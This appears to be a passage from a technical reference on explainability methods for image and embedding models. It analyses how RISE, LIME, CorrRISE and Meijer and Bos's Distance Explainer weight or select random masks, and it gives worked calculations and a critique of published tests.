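The bee and fly example shows how this can happen. For pairs of images, the "embedding" was a classifier's 1,000 class probabilities. If the classifier gives 0.98 to "bee" for one photograph and 0.98 to "fly" for the other, the two vectors are almost at right angles and their cosine distance is close to 1. If a mask then lowers "bee" to 0.90 and the lost probability spreads evenly over the other classes, the distance to the fly falls by only about 0.0001 (own calculation).

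Other pairs behave differently. For two photographs of bees, the distance starts near 0 and rises sharply once the classifier stops recognising the masked bee. Meijer and Bos put the largest rise at about 0.979, which is the Euclidean distance between the vectors they give. The cosine distance between those vectors is 0.97 (own calculation).

To see why nearly equal weights ruin a RISE sum, write each weight as the mean weight w̄ plus a deviation δᵢ. The sum splits into two parts:

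Σᵢ wᵢ Mᵢ(λ) = w̄ · Σᵢ Mᵢ(λ) + Σᵢ δᵢ Mᵢ(λ)

The first part measures only how often the masks kept the pixel, so any information the map gives about the model comes from the second part.

If each of 1,000 masks keeps a pixel with probability one half, the number of masks that keep it averages 500, with a standard deviation of about 16. The mean weight is close to 1 for the bee and the fly, so the first part also has a standard deviation of about 16 across pixels. If no deviation exceeds 0.0001, the second part can't exceed 0.05, and only a pixel visible in exactly the 500 masks with the larger distances could reach that value. The map is therefore almost entirely coverage noise, which is at least 300 times as strong as the model's contribution (own calculations).

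A realistic signal is even weaker. DIANNA's *Source code for rise_image* uses 1,000 masks and an 8 × 8 grid of cells by default. Suppose 16 of the 64 cells account equally for all the variation in the distances, which have a standard deviation of 0.0001. Each of those cells then shifts the sum by about 0.0125, which is about 1/1,300 of the coverage noise. The noise shrinks relative to the signal only with the square root of the number of masks, so it would take about 1.6 billion masks for the two to be equal (own calculations). RISE's soft mask edges reduce the typical variation in the count from 16 to about 11, but they also smooth it into patches that are easy to mistake for parts of an object.

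Meijer and Bos describe the differences as too small to be numerically significant in RISE, which they note was designed for weights between 0 and 1. However, the spread of the weights matters only relative to their mean. Multiplying every weight by 10,000 would enlarge the differences but leave the picture unchanged, because the coverage noise would grow by the same factor.

Whether the sum works can depend on the choice between distance and similarity, and neither is safe for every pair. In the bee and fly example, weighting by similarity (1 minus the distance) gives a mean weight of about 0.0001 and shrinks the coverage part from 16 to about 0.0016, so the signal of 0.0125 would stand out (own calculations). For two bees, distance works better because it stays close to 0 under most masks, while similarity stays close to 1.

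S-RISE has the same weakness in a milder form. For a pixel that has no effect, keeping the mean in the weights multiplies the random error by

√( 1 + (w̄/σ)² )

where σ is the standard deviation of the weights. If the similarities for a matching pair averaged 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the factor would be about 6, and making up for it would take 37 times as many masks. For the bee and the fly it is about 10,000 (own calculations).

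Weights that differ by 0.0001 around a mean of 1 give an effective sample size of almost exactly N. LIME's regression can still produce a good map with such weights, but an uncentred RISE sum shows little except coverage.

### Exponential weights

Meijer and Bos first tried to fix the weights by making them proportional to aᵈ, where d is the distance and a is a number around 20. They had to choose a different value of a for every instance to get a sensible map. In many cases, too few masks received most of the weight, which left the mask imprint described earlier.

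The printed numbers don't account for this. The table shows how the formula changes distances for a given gap between the smallest and largest (own calculations).

| Gap between distances | Largest weight divided by smallest, with a = 20 | Value of a that would make this ratio 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.0003 | about 10^13,010 |
| 0.01 | 1.03 | about 10^130 |
| 0.1 | 1.35 | about 10^13 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 |

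With a gap of 0.0001, a base of 20 triples the relative differences between weights, but the coverage noise is still at least 100 times the signal. A base near 20 has a visible effect only when the distances span a range close to 1, as they might for the two bees.

Even then, the weights can't concentrate on a handful of masks. If the largest weight is R times the smallest, the effective sample size is at least 4R/(1 + R)² times the number of masks. For R = 20 this is 18%, or 181 of 1,000 masks. In that worst case 48 masks share half the weight, which might leave faint traces of their shapes. An effective sample size of 10 would require a ratio of about 400, so the distances would have to span about 2 (own calculations). The cosine distance between two lists of probabilities can't exceed 1. For general embeddings it can reach 2, but only when the vectors point in opposite directions.

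The account would make sense if the distances had first been divided by their standard deviation. If the distances followed a bell curve, 1,000 masks would then have an effective sample size of about 11, and the heaviest mask would hold about a quarter of the weight (own calculations). That would leave mask shapes visible in the map, as Meijer and Bos observed. Rescaling the distances to run from 0 to 1 would not be enough, because the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest would again be 20. Meijer and Bos mention no rescaling in their paper, and there is no mention of it in the usage notes for DIANNA's *distance_explainer*, the published package. The reported symptoms are plausible for an exponential weight in general, but they don't follow from a base of 20 applied to differences of 0.0001.

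Pairs whose distances spread by different amounts need different values of the base a. Adding a constant to every distance multiplies every exponential weight by the same number, which doesn't change the picture, but multiplying the distances by a constant has the same effect as changing a. The table shows how extreme the adjustment becomes.

Exponential weights also fail to fix the original fault, because they are all positive and their mean still multiplies the coverage count. Raising *a* makes the deviations larger relative to the mean, which reduces coverage noise, but it also concentrates the weight on fewer masks, which increases mask imprint. Meijer and Bos then stopped weighting masks and selected them by rank instead. They don't report trying simpler fixes that remove the mean.

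### Centring, coverage and correlation

Centring subtracts the mean output from every weight before the masks are added up:

Σᵢ (wᵢ − w̄) Mᵢ(λ) = Σᵢ wᵢ Mᵢ(λ) − w̄ · Σᵢ Mᵢ(λ)

Centring subtracts exactly the first part of the split above, leaving only the deviations. For the earlier classifier that always returns 0.5, it replaces the misleading scores of 0.625 and 0.375 with 0 for both superpixels. In the example with 16 relevant cells, the random error is now about 0.0016, so the signal of 0.0125 is eight times the error, compared with 1/1,300 of it before centring (own calculation). The masks and model outputs are the same with and without centring.

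Centring needs no new model calls. A user who has only the finished RISE sum can centre it by subtracting the mean output times the sum of the masks. When the outputs are very similar, it is better to subtract the mean from each output before summing, because adding a thousand numbers close to 1 in single precision rounds away some of the differences.

A second repair divides each pixel's sum by its actual coverage instead of the expected coverage, which gives

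Σᵢ wᵢ Mᵢ(λ) / Σᵢ Mᵢ(λ) = w̄ + Σᵢ δᵢ Mᵢ(λ) / Σᵢ Mᵢ(λ)

For masks of zeros and ones, this is the average output over the masks that kept the pixel. The coverage term becomes the constant w̄, which doesn't affect the colours when they run from the heatmap's lowest value to its highest. With the constant classifier, both superpixels score 0.5, so the heatmap is flat, as it should be.

The third repair is to compute, for each pixel, the Pearson correlation between the outputs and the mask values:

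r(λ) = Σᵢ (wᵢ − w̄)(Mᵢ(λ) − M̄(λ)) / ( √Σᵢ (wᵢ − w̄)² · √Σᵢ (Mᵢ(λ) − M̄(λ))² )

M̄(λ) is the pixel's average mask value. The numerator equals the centred sum because the deviations wᵢ − w̄ add up to zero, so subtracting M̄(λ) changes nothing. Dividing by the denominator normalizes for the spread of the outputs and of the pixel's mask values.

Replacing every output w by αw + β, with α positive, leaves the map unchanged. The mean becomes αw̄ + β, so each deviation becomes α(wᵢ − w̄), and α cancels between the numerator and the denominator. If α is negative, the map changes sign, so a map made from similarities is the exact negative of one made from distances. No base or exponent needs tuning, whether the outputs differ by 0.0001 or by 1.

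These repairs give different results when some pixels are more likely to be kept than others. The Netherlands eScience Center's *Masking time-series for eXplainable AI* states that RISE and LIME need every time step to have the same probability of being masked, and gives the mask a random offset to ensure this. Without such an offset, pixels near an edge can be masked systematically more or less often than others, and using more masks doesn't correct this. Suppose masks keep a pixel with probability p, the mean output is higher by b when the pixel is visible, and the outputs have standard deviation s. The table gives the pixel's expected score (own calculations).

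| Method | Score | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred sum, divided by N | p(1 − p)b | 0.25b | 0.09b |
| Division by coverage, minus w̄ | (1 − p)b | 0.50b | 0.10b |
| Correlation | √(p(1 − p)) · b/s | 0.50b/s | 0.30b/s |
| Mean when kept minus mean when hidden | b | b | b |

All four give a score of zero to a pixel with no effect, whatever its coverage. Only the last gives the same score to two equally important pixels with different coverage, so it is the safest choice for binary masks with uneven coverage. It becomes noisy when the masks almost always keep or almost always hide a pixel.

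With correlation, a reader can judge which scores could be due to chance, provided the map's colour scale shows the actual correlations. With 1,000 masks, the correlation for a pixel that has no effect has a standard deviation of about 0.03. But correlation hides how much the output changed. It would scale up rounding errors in an otherwise constant output to the same range as a real effect, so the map should include the spread of the raw outputs.

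### CorrRISE

In face recognition, the same research group moved from the plain sum to correlation. CorrRISE, which Lu and colleagues introduced in 2023, hides random square patches of photograph A and computes the similarity of each masked copy to the unmasked photograph B. It then correlates these similarities with the mask values at each pixel. Positive correlations mark regions that increase the similarity the model computes, and negative ones mark regions that reduce it. The method then repeats the process with B masked instead. It never masks both photographs at once, because the model might match two unrelated faces based on their masks.

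Each mask hides ten patches of 30 × 30 pixels in a 112 × 112 image. If every patch lies entirely inside the image, a pixel near the centre stays visible in about 25% of masks and a corner pixel in more than 99% (own calculation). Even if the model's output were the same for every mask, a plain sum would make the corners about four times as bright as the centre. Correlation removes this offset, but a corner's score would then depend on the one or two masks in 1,000 that hid it.

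Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2024), in *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems*, ran the larger evaluation, using 1,000 masks instead of the first version's 500. They removed the highest-scoring pixels from pairs of matching faces in steps, measured ArcFace's accuracy at each step, and took the area under the resulting curve. A lower area means the map ranked the important pixels higher. They also added pixels to a blank image in the same order, and for this test a higher area is better. The table covers two of their three datasets, LFW (Labeled Faces in the Wild) and CPLFW, a version of LFW with larger differences in pose. xFace is an earlier method that occludes faces systematically.

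| Method | LFW, removal | LFW, insertion | CPLFW, removal | CPLFW, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, adapted | 35.7 | 80.8 | 26.6 | 72.7 |
| RISE, adapted | 34.5 | 82.8 | 31.3 | 68.2 |
| xFace | 25.5 | 87.1 | 20.7 | 76.7 |
| CorrRISE, 100 masks | 24.8 | 87.0 | 19.0 | 77.7 |
| CorrRISE, 1,000 masks | 23.4 | 87.2 | 18.0 | 78.5 |

CorrRISE performs much better than the adapted RISE, but the two differ in more than the formula, because the RISE and LIME adaptations came from another group's code, with its own masks. Two tests on LFW suggest that the masks explain little of the gap. Replacing CorrRISE's binary masks with Gaussian ones raised the removal score by only 1.2 points, and cutting the number of masks to 100 raised it by 1.4, compared with a gap of 11 points to RISE. The rest of the gap most likely comes from how the masks are combined. Applying the plain sum, the centred sum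 and the correlation to one stored set of masks and similarities would settle the question and require almost no extra computation.

CorrRISE did much worse on non-matching faces, where the map should show which regions make two faces different. Its removal score on LFW was 79.6, compared with 45.0 for the best method, which uses the model's gradients. Lu and colleagues explain that two different faces have a low similarity to begin with, so hiding parts of one barely changes it. Correlation can rescale small changes in similarity, but it can't identify the dissimilar regions if the masks produce no changes that reflect them.

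Their partial remedy changes the output that the masks are correlated with. For each mask they build a hybrid face, which shows photograph A where the mask hides it and photograph B everywhere else. If the mask covers a region where the two faces differ, the hybrid contains exactly that region of A and its similarity to B drops. The new output is

s(masked A, B) + λ · s(hybrid, B), with λ = ( s(A, B) − 1 ) / ( s(A, B) + 1 )

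where s is the cosine similarity. For unrelated faces with a similarity of 0, λ is −1 and the hybrid counts fully. For identical embeddings it is 0 and the hybrid has no influence. The removal score on LFW improved from 79.6 to 63.7, still well behind the gradient method, while the insertion score rose from 90.2 to 93.6, the best of those tested. The similarity maps became slightly worse on most measures. It took a more informative comparison to improve these maps, since the correlation step was the same before and after.

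### Why LIME's regression avoids the problem

In LIME, the distance to the reference item would replace the output y. Distances such as 0.9999 and 0.9998 are then not a problem, because the intercept β₀ absorbs their shared component.

For any choice of coefficients, the intercept that minimises the squared error is

β₀ = ȳ − β · z̄

where ȳ and z̄ are the averages of the outputs and the masks, each weighted by proximity. Putting this back into the error for one mask gives

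(yᵢ − ȳ) − β · (zᵢ − z̄)

The fit already centres both the outputs and the masks. Adding 1 to every output raises the intercept β₀ by 1 and doesn't change the other coefficients. Dividing every output by 10,000 divides every coefficient by 10,000, so a heatmap scaled to its own maximum looks the same. Both results hold with the ridge penalty, because it applies to the coefficients but not to the intercept.

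Regression also corrects an error that remains after centring or correlation. Among 1,000 coin-flip masks, two superpixels typically have a chance correlation of about 0.03, positive or negative. A method that scores each superpixel separately therefore shifts the other superpixels' scores up or down by about 3% of a strong superpixel's effect (own calculation). Regression separates the effects by estimating them together, but it needs clearly more effective masks than coefficients. This is feasible for 84 superpixels but not for the 50,176 pixels of a RISE map, where the randomly shifted grid gives almost every pixel its own mask values. Correlation remains the practical option for RISE.

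## Keeping a fixed fraction of masks by rank

After exponential weights failed, Meijer and Bos stopped using the size of each distance and kept only its place in the order. Their method, Distance Explainer, sorts the masks by the distances they produce and builds the map from the two ends of the list. With the default settings, it works as follows:

1. Run the model once on the reference item and store its embedding.
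2. Draw 1,000 random masks as RISE does, from an 8 × 8 grid whose cells each stay visible with probability one half.
3. Apply each mask to the item being explained, embed the result, and compute its cosine distance to the stored embedding.
4. Sort the masks by this distance.
5. Keep the 100 closest and the 100 farthest, and discard the other 800.
6. At each pixel, add up the values of the closest masks and subtract those of the farthest.

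The method never masks the reference item, so it can be anything the model can embed. Meijer and Bos used CLIP, which embeds images and captions in the same space, to explain an image of a bee relative to captions such as "a flower".

### Which sign means closer

Dividing both sums by the number of masks in each group, K, changes only the scale of the map and makes it easier to interpret:

S(λ) = (average of M(λ) over the K closest masks) − (average of M(λ) over the K farthest masks)

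For masks of zeros and ones, each average is the share of the group that keeps pixel λ. Let p be the probability that a mask keeps the pixel, and t the fraction of masks taken from each end. Bayes' rule then gives

S(λ) ≈ (p/t) · [ P(mask is among the closest | pixel kept) − P(mask is among the farthest | pixel kept) ]

If the pixel has no effect, both probabilities equal t and the score is zero. If keeping the pixel brings the two items closer, the first probability rises above t and the second falls below it, so the score is positive. If keeping the pixel pushes the items apart, the score is negative.

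Meijer and Bos describe the two ends inconsistently, which makes the derivation useful. When they introduce the method, they argue that a low distance "to the original image" means the mask hid little of importance, so low-distance masks should highlight the least salient regions. That argument fits RELAX, which compares a masked input with its own unmasked version, but Distance Explainer measures the distance to the reference item. In the same passage, they use "top" for the largest distances, but later they use it for the masks that bring the items closer. The later usage, in which they multiply the other end by −1, agrees with the derivation.

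You can check a program's sign on a photograph with two objects. Meijer and Bos compared a photograph of a dog and a car with a picture of a car, and the map showed the car reducing the distance and the dog increasing it. When they used another dog as the reference, the dog reduced the distance and the car increased it.

Selecting masks by rank sets the zero point at the average masked copy rather than the unmasked image. For two images of bees, the distance is close to 0 before masking, so nearly every mask increases it, and the "closest" masks are the ones that increase it least.

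### Ten masks by hand

In this invented example, a photograph of a bee has four superpixels, and the reference item is a fly. Keeping the wings lowers the distance by about 0.00004, and keeping the stripes raises it by about 0.00002. The flower and the background have no effect. The distances also contain irregularities of up to 0.000002. The table lists ten masks in sorted order.

| Wings | Stripes | Flower | Background | Distance |
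|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.999909 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.999911 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.999912 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.999928 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.999931 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.999948 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.999951 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.999969 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.999970 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.999972 |

Each of the four superpixels is visible in five masks, so a RISE sum with the distances as weights would give them all a score of 5.000, to three decimals.

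Taking 30% from each end selects the first three and the last three masks. All of the first three keep the wings, none keeps the stripes, and two keep each of the others. Among the last three, none keeps the wings, all keep the stripes, and one keeps each of the others. The scores are the differences:

- wings: 1 − 0 = 1
- stripes: 0 − 1 = −1
- flower: 2/3 − 1/3 = 0.33
- background: 2/3 − 1/3 = 0.33

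The scores for the wings and stripes have the right signs, although the distances differ only in the fifth decimal place. But their scores are equal in size, even though the wings have twice the effect of the stripes. The flower and the background get a third of the maximum score by chance, and a larger sample would reduce these scores.

Taking 10% from each end would leave one mask in each group, and the scores would be 1, −1, −1 and 1. The background would look as important as the wings, and the map would just show the shapes of two masks. A fixed percentage prevents mask imprint only if it leaves enough masks in each group.

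### What ranking fixes

Multiplying every distance by 10,000 does not change the order of the masks, and neither does replacing each distance d with aᵈ for any base a above 1. The method therefore selects the same masks and produces the same map, so the base that Meijer and Bos previously had to tune for every pair no longer matters. A decreasing transformation, such as turning distances into similarities, swaps the two ends of the ranking and reverses the map's sign.

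For embeddings scaled to length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance, so both give the same map. The maps can differ when lengths vary, as with the classifier outputs that Meijer and Bos used as image embeddings. Those vectors are shorter when the classifier is less certain, which also tends to shrink Euclidean distances, so Meijer and Bos chose cosine.

Selection amounts to giving the closest masks a weight of +1, the farthest −1 and the rest 0. These weights add up to zero, so any pixel coverage common to both groups cancels, as it does with centring. The selected masks all count equally, and with the default settings there are always 200 of them. Nearly equal distances therefore can't make the weights nearly equal, and a few extreme distances can't dominate the map.

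This guarantee fails if the computer stores many distances as the same number. Just below 1, single-precision numbers are about 0.00000006 apart, so distances spread over 0.0001 can take about 1,700 different values. If the spread were 0.000001, they could take only about 17, and the sorting routine's treatment of ties would decide which masks were kept (own calculations). Ranking by similarity helps with pairs like the bee and the fly, because floating-point numbers are much closer together near 0 than near 1.

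### What changing the settings did

Meijer and Bos tested different fractions on the bee and the fly, using the ResNet50 classifier, and judged the maps by eye. They first built maps from only the closest or only the farthest masks. After they reversed the sign of one map, the two patterns were almost indistinguishable. The patterns also changed little as the fraction rose from 10% to 50%.

This similarity is expected when the distances spread evenly around their average, because a pixel that is unusually common in the closest masks is then unusually rare in the farthest. Combining equal numbers of masks from both ends doubles the signal but increases the random error only by a factor of √2, so the noise relative to the signal falls by 29%, as it would with twice as many masks (own calculation). Subtraction also removes differences in coverage, which remain in a one-sided map. If 90% of masks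 keep a pixel near an edge, that pixel would score about 0.9 in a map of the closest masks even if it had no effect.

Meijer and Bos chose the two-sided version because it uses more data and averages out more noise. When they varied its fraction, they saw that values above 10% made no meaningful difference to the highlighted regions or the noise, so they made 10% the default.

Keeping masks from both ends of the ranking loses its advantage when one end carries little information. With two bees, most masks may leave the distance near 0 while a few raise it sharply. If the distances followed an exponential distribution, which has many small values and a long upper tail, the farthest 10% of masks would be as informative as both ends combined, provided the expected coverage were subtracted (own calculation). The closest masks would differ so little from typical ones that including them would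 add as much noise as signal.

The keep probability affected the content of the maps more than the selection fraction did. For the bee image and its captions, values between about 0.4 and 0.6 worked best, and noisy spots appeared as the value approached 0 or 1. For a photograph of a car compared with the caption "a bicycle", the map highlighted the wheels when masks kept 1% to 10% of the image, and the body of the car when they kept 20% to 90%. A wheel may look like part of a bicycle on its own, but not when the rest of the car is visible. Meijer and Bos therefore recommend trying several keep probabilities.

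They also found that the maps became fainter as the keep probability moved towards 0 or 1. This is partly because a pixel's mask values have a standard deviation of 0.5 when masks keep it half the time, but only 0.3 when they keep it 10% or 90% of the time. However, the smaller spread shrinks the signal and the random error together, so it makes a map fainter but not noisier (own calculation). The extra noise must come from a weaker relation between the pixels and the distance.

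Grids of 2 × 2 and 4 × 4 were too coarse for the bee, while grids finer than 32 × 32 produced mostly noise. Between 8 × 8 and 16 × 16, the map outlined features such as the wings more precisely. More masks reduced the noise from fine grids. Comparisons with captions needed more masks than comparisons between images, and some maps, including that of a flower compared with the caption "a car", stabilised only at around 5,000 masks.

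### Why 10% and 50% look alike

A calculation made for this reference shows why the fraction matters so little. Suppose the distances are normally distributed, and whether a pixel is kept has a weak linear correlation of size r with them. Let z be the cut-off, in standard deviations from the mean, beyond which a fraction t of the distances lies, and let φ(z) be the standard normal density at z.

The distances in each selected group are on average φ(z)/t standard deviations from the overall mean. If σ is the standard deviation of the pixel's mask values, the pixel's average therefore differs between the two groups by

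2rσ · φ(z)/t

With N masks in total, each group contains tN masks, and the random error of that difference is

σ · √( 2/(tN) )

Dividing the signal by the error and squaring gives r²N · 2φ(z)²/t. A correlation over all N masks would give r²N, so selection preserves this share of the information:

2φ(z)² / t

| Fraction from each end | Masks used of 1,000 | Information kept | Random error compared with full correlation |
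|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 14% | 2.7 times |
| 5% | 100 | 43% | 1.5 times |
| 10% | 200 | 62% | 1.27 times |
| 20% | 400 | 78% | 1.13 times |
| 27% | 540 | 81% | 1.11 times |
| 50% | 1,000 | 64% | 1.25 times |

Keeping 10% of the masks preserves almost the same amount of information as keeping 50%, and the maximum lies between them. Even at the maximum, the random error is only 13% lower than at 10%, a difference that is hard to see in a heatmap. The sweep therefore doesn't show that 10% is special. Below 10%, the error rises quickly, and the reported tests don't cover that range.

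At 50%, the method uses every mask but gives one ranked just above or below the middle the same weight as one at the extreme. Meijer and Bos built maps from the discarded masks and found almost no signal in the centre of the ranking, with the expected pattern emerging from the noise as they moved outwards. The same assumptions predict that the signal in the second 10% of masks from each end is 60% as strong as in the outermost 10%, falling to 39%, 22% and 7% in the next three groups, with the same random error in each (own calculations).

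The 27% rule comes from test theory. To check whether a question separates strong candidates from weak ones, a test designer can compare the share of correct answers in the highest- and lowest-scoring groups. Here, each mask corresponds to a candidate, each pixel to a question, and the distance to the total score. Truman Kelley discussed the choice of upper and lower groups in a 1939 article on validating test items. Cureton (1957), in *The upper and lower twenty-seven per cent rule*, gave a simpler derivation, showed that the best fraction becomes 33% when scores are spread uniformly, and criticised the assumption that scores follow a normal distribution.

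Gelman and Park (2009), in *Splitting a Predictor at the Upper Quarter or Third and the Lower Quarter or Third*, worked out the efficiency for several distributions. They found that short tails favour larger groups and long tails favour smaller ones:

| Distribution | Best fraction from each end | Efficiency at the best fraction | Efficiency when split in half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 33% | 89% | 75% |
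| Normal | 27% | 81% | 63% |
| Laplace | 18% | 74% | 49% |
| t with 4 degrees of freedom | 21% | 69% | 52% |

For Distance Explainer's default of 10%, the same formula gives 49% if the distances are uniformly distributed and 68% if they follow a Laplace distribution, which has longer tails than the normal distribution (own calculations). A histogram of the stored distances can therefore help in choosing the fraction.

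These figures apply only to weak effects. In *Gary McClelland agrees with me that dichotomizing continuous variable is a bad idea*, Gelman (2015) quotes McClelland's objection that they hold only at zero correlation, because selecting extreme cases changes the remaining variation. The objection matters less for these maps, where many pixels usually share the effect. If 16 grid cells contributed equally to all the variation in distance, each would have a correlation of 0.25 and account for about 6% of it (own calculation). The formula would be unreliable for a single superpixel that controls most of the distance.

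Ranking can also keep every mask, by replacing each distance with its rank and correlating the ranks with the mask values. This keeps about 95% of the information under the same assumptions (own calculation). Applying any increasing transformation to the distances still gives the same map, and no single mask can dominate it. Meijer and Bos don't report a comparison with this option.

### What selection costs

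Discarding masks saves no model calls, because the method must compute all 1,000 distances before it can rank the masks. In the normal case, the default map is about as precise as a full correlation from 620 masks. A user who has stored the distances can change the fraction from 10% to 27% with almost no extra computation.

Selection also loses the size of the effect. A score of 0.4 means that the closest masks kept the pixel 40 percentage points more often than the farthest masks did, whether the distance changed by 0.00001 or by 0.5. Two maps with equally bright regions may therefore describe very different effects, so the map should be shown with the spread of the raw distances, as with correlation. Within one map, a score can't exceed 1, so effects of very different strength can get similar scores, as the wings and stripes did.

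Another problem is that any set of different numbers can be ranked, even if the numbers are pure noise. With 100 hard-edged masks in each group, the random error for an irrelevant grid cell is about 0.07. Among 64 such cells, the largest score would typically be about 0.18, positive or negative. A heatmap scaled to its own maximum would show that cell as brightly as a real feature. In the example with 16 relevant cells, each relevant cell would score about 0.44 (own calculations).

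The unscaled scores are therefore worth reporting. Randomly reassigning the stored distances to the masks and rebuilding the map many times also shows how high a peak chance alone can produce, and it requires no new model calls. If the real map's highest peak falls within that range, the map provides no evidence that any region mattered. A higher peak shows that the model responded to what the masks hid or to the masks themselves, since black regions can also move an embedding.

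### Selecting by threshold or by neighbours

Other methods select observations by their proximity to the original input. In *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit*, Geada, Teofili and colleagues (2021) describe a version of LIME for business decision systems such as credit scoring. It generates samples close to the original input and discards any with a proximity weight below a fixed threshold, set to 0.8 in their experiments. The remaining weights all lie between 0.8 and 1, so the effective sample size is at least 98% of the number of samples kept (own calculation). Nearly all the effect of the proximity weights therefore comes from discarding samples rather than from weighting the rest.

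An absolute threshold controls how close the samples are but not how many are kept. With LIME's default image kernel, a weight of 0.8 requires a mask to keep about 69% of the superpixels. About 17% of coin-flip masks pass when there are 10 superpixels, but only about one in 6,000 pass when there are 84 (own calculations). Geada and colleagues reduce this problem by drawing nearby samples to begin with. TrustyAI's documentation lists a threshold of 0.83, 300 samples, and a minimum of 10 that must pass the filter. TrustyAI also selects six features by default, and 10 rows are very few for estimating six coefficients and an intercept.

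*DLIME* (Zafar and Khan, 2019) uses no random samples. It divides the training data into clusters, finds the training case nearest to the patient being explained, and fits a linear model to every case in that neighbour's cluster. On three medical datasets, Zafar and Khan explained one randomly chosen patient ten times for each of two models. Repeated LIME explanations differed by an average Jaccard distance of 9% to 58%, while DLIME's never changed.

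DLIME is perfectly stable because it has no random step, so its stability isn't evidence of accuracy. Each dataset had only two clusters, which makes the neighbourhood large, but it can still contain few cases. The hepatitis data had 80 usable patients with 20 features, and with 80% of the patients used for training, a cluster would contain 32 on average (own calculation). The number of cases depends on the cluster, so DLIME fixes neither a sample size nor a maximum distance.

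Local regression comes closest to keeping a fixed fraction. *Robust Locally Weighted Regression and Smoothing Scatterplots* (Cleveland, 1979) introduced the method now known as lowess, which fits a separate line around each point of a scatterplot. Each fit uses only the nearest fraction f of the data, where f is set by the user. Among the points used, nearer ones get more weight, according to TIBCO's documentation. The kernel widens where data are sparse and narrows where they are dense, so its width adapts without a separate search.

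Keeping a fixed fraction of LIME's masks would guarantee enough observations but not a local explanation. If an image has 84 superpixels and each is hidden with probability 1/2, the 10% of masks closest to the original image still hide about 40% of it (own calculation).

TrustyAI, DLIME and lowess select by distance between inputs, whereas Distance Explainer selects by distance between model outputs. Applying its rule to LIME would therefore bias the surrogate. If a user fitted LIME's regression only to the masks with the highest and lowest 10% of outputs, a superpixel with a weak effect would get a coefficient about 3.2 times too large (own calculation, for normally distributed outputs). Removing the moderate outputs makes each superpixel's effect look larger than it is. Distance Explainer avoids this error because it compares how often each group of masks keeps a pixel and never estimates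 the size of the change in output.

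## Testing whether selection reduces artefacts

Meijer and Bos adopted fixed-fraction selection because it ensures "a fixed percentage of effective masks", and they conclude that it avoids masking artefacts. The default settings guarantee the percentage by always giving 200 masks equal weight, but whether the maps then contain fewer artefacts has to be tested by building maps with each rule from the same masks.

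Their paper has no such comparison, since it shows no map made with exponential weights and gives no measurements for one. The claim therefore rests on their visual judgement of earlier maps that don't appear in the paper. They ran four tests on the finished method, but most of these would not detect the artefacts in question.

### What the published tests can detect

Meijer and Bos repeated each explanation with different random seeds to see how much a map depends on the masks drawn. They took the standard deviation of each pixel's score across the repeats and averaged it over the map. The last column is a prediction made for this reference.

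| Masks | Bee and fly | Flower and car | Dog with car, and car | Predicted from the masks alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.139 | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.149 |
| 500 | 0.064 | 0.062 | 0.062 | 0.067 |
| 2,000 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.033 |

The spread falls almost exactly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of masks. The prediction uses the earlier formula for the random error of a two-sided selection, σ√(2/(tN)), with σ of about one third for RISE's soft-edged masks. It uses no information about the model or the photographs, yet comes within about 8% of every measured value. A model that returned random distances would produce almost the same table. The falling spread therefore shows that averaging reduces random error as expected, but not that the maps contain real structure.

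The table also can't show which pairs need more masks, because that depends on how strong the signal is. Meijer and Bos found two cases with the CLIP model where 1,000 masks were not enough. When a photograph of a dog and two partly hidden cars was compared with the caption "a dog", the dog and the cars were stable at 1,000 masks, but a negative highlight on one wheel began to settle only at about 5,000. When the flower was compared with "a car", noise around the flower persisted at 2,000. Going from 1,000 to 5,000 masks cuts the random error by about 55% (own calculation), so these details were probably real but weak.

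Average sensitivity measures how much a map changes when the image has slight noise added. Meijer and Bos made 20 noisy copies of the bee photograph, with a noise level of 10% of the pixel range, and rebuilt the map from 500 masks for each copy. They divided the change in the map by the size of the original map and got 0.06 for the bee and the fly and 0.04 for two bees, on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 1.

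These values are low, but every copy used the same masks. Although this was a reasonable way to isolate the effect of the noise, it also keeps coverage noise the same in every map, so coverage noise doesn't raise the score. An uncentred RISE sum of distances near 1 is almost entirely coverage noise, yet it would score about 0.001 or lower (own calculation). The method that Meijer and Bos abandoned would therefore look better on this measure than its replacement.

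Incremental deletion is more informative. It paints over pixels in the order given by the map and records the distance to the reference item at each step. For the two bees, starting with the pixels that reduced the distance according to the map raised it almost to its maximum once about 15% were gone. Deleting pixels at random changed the distance little until about 55% were gone, and starting with the pixels that increased it according to the map changed it little until the last 5%. These differences show that the map identified pixels that affected the distance.

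The result for the bee and the fly was weaker. Deleting the least fly-like pixels first reduced the distance far more than random deletion, but deleting the most fly-like pixels first had about the same effect as random deletion. Meijer and Bos explain that the classifier was already confident that the photograph showed a bee, so removing fly-like parts could hardly move its prediction further from "fly". Deletion therefore confirmed only the part of the map that marks the least fly-like pixels. The paper presents curves for only these two pairs and only one combining rule.

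Layer randomisation tests whether a map depends on what the model has learned. Meijer and Bos cumulatively shuffled the weights within the layers of VGG16, rebuilt the map of the bee and the fly from 1,000 masks, and computed its rank correlation with the original map. When they started from the last layer, the correlation was 0.09 after one layer and stayed between −0.27 and 0.28. When they started from the first layer, it was 0.30 after one layer and between −0.18 and 0.22 after that. Two unrelated maps built on an 8 × 8 grid typically have a correlation of about 0.12 in either direction (own calculation), so little of the original map survived.

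This is the closest the paper comes to a test for coverage noise. If each run reused the same masks, a map made mostly of coverage noise would have kept a correlation near 1 after the model was scrambled. But the test can't detect mask imprint, because scrambling the model changes which masks have extreme distances, so the imprint would change along with the rest of the map.

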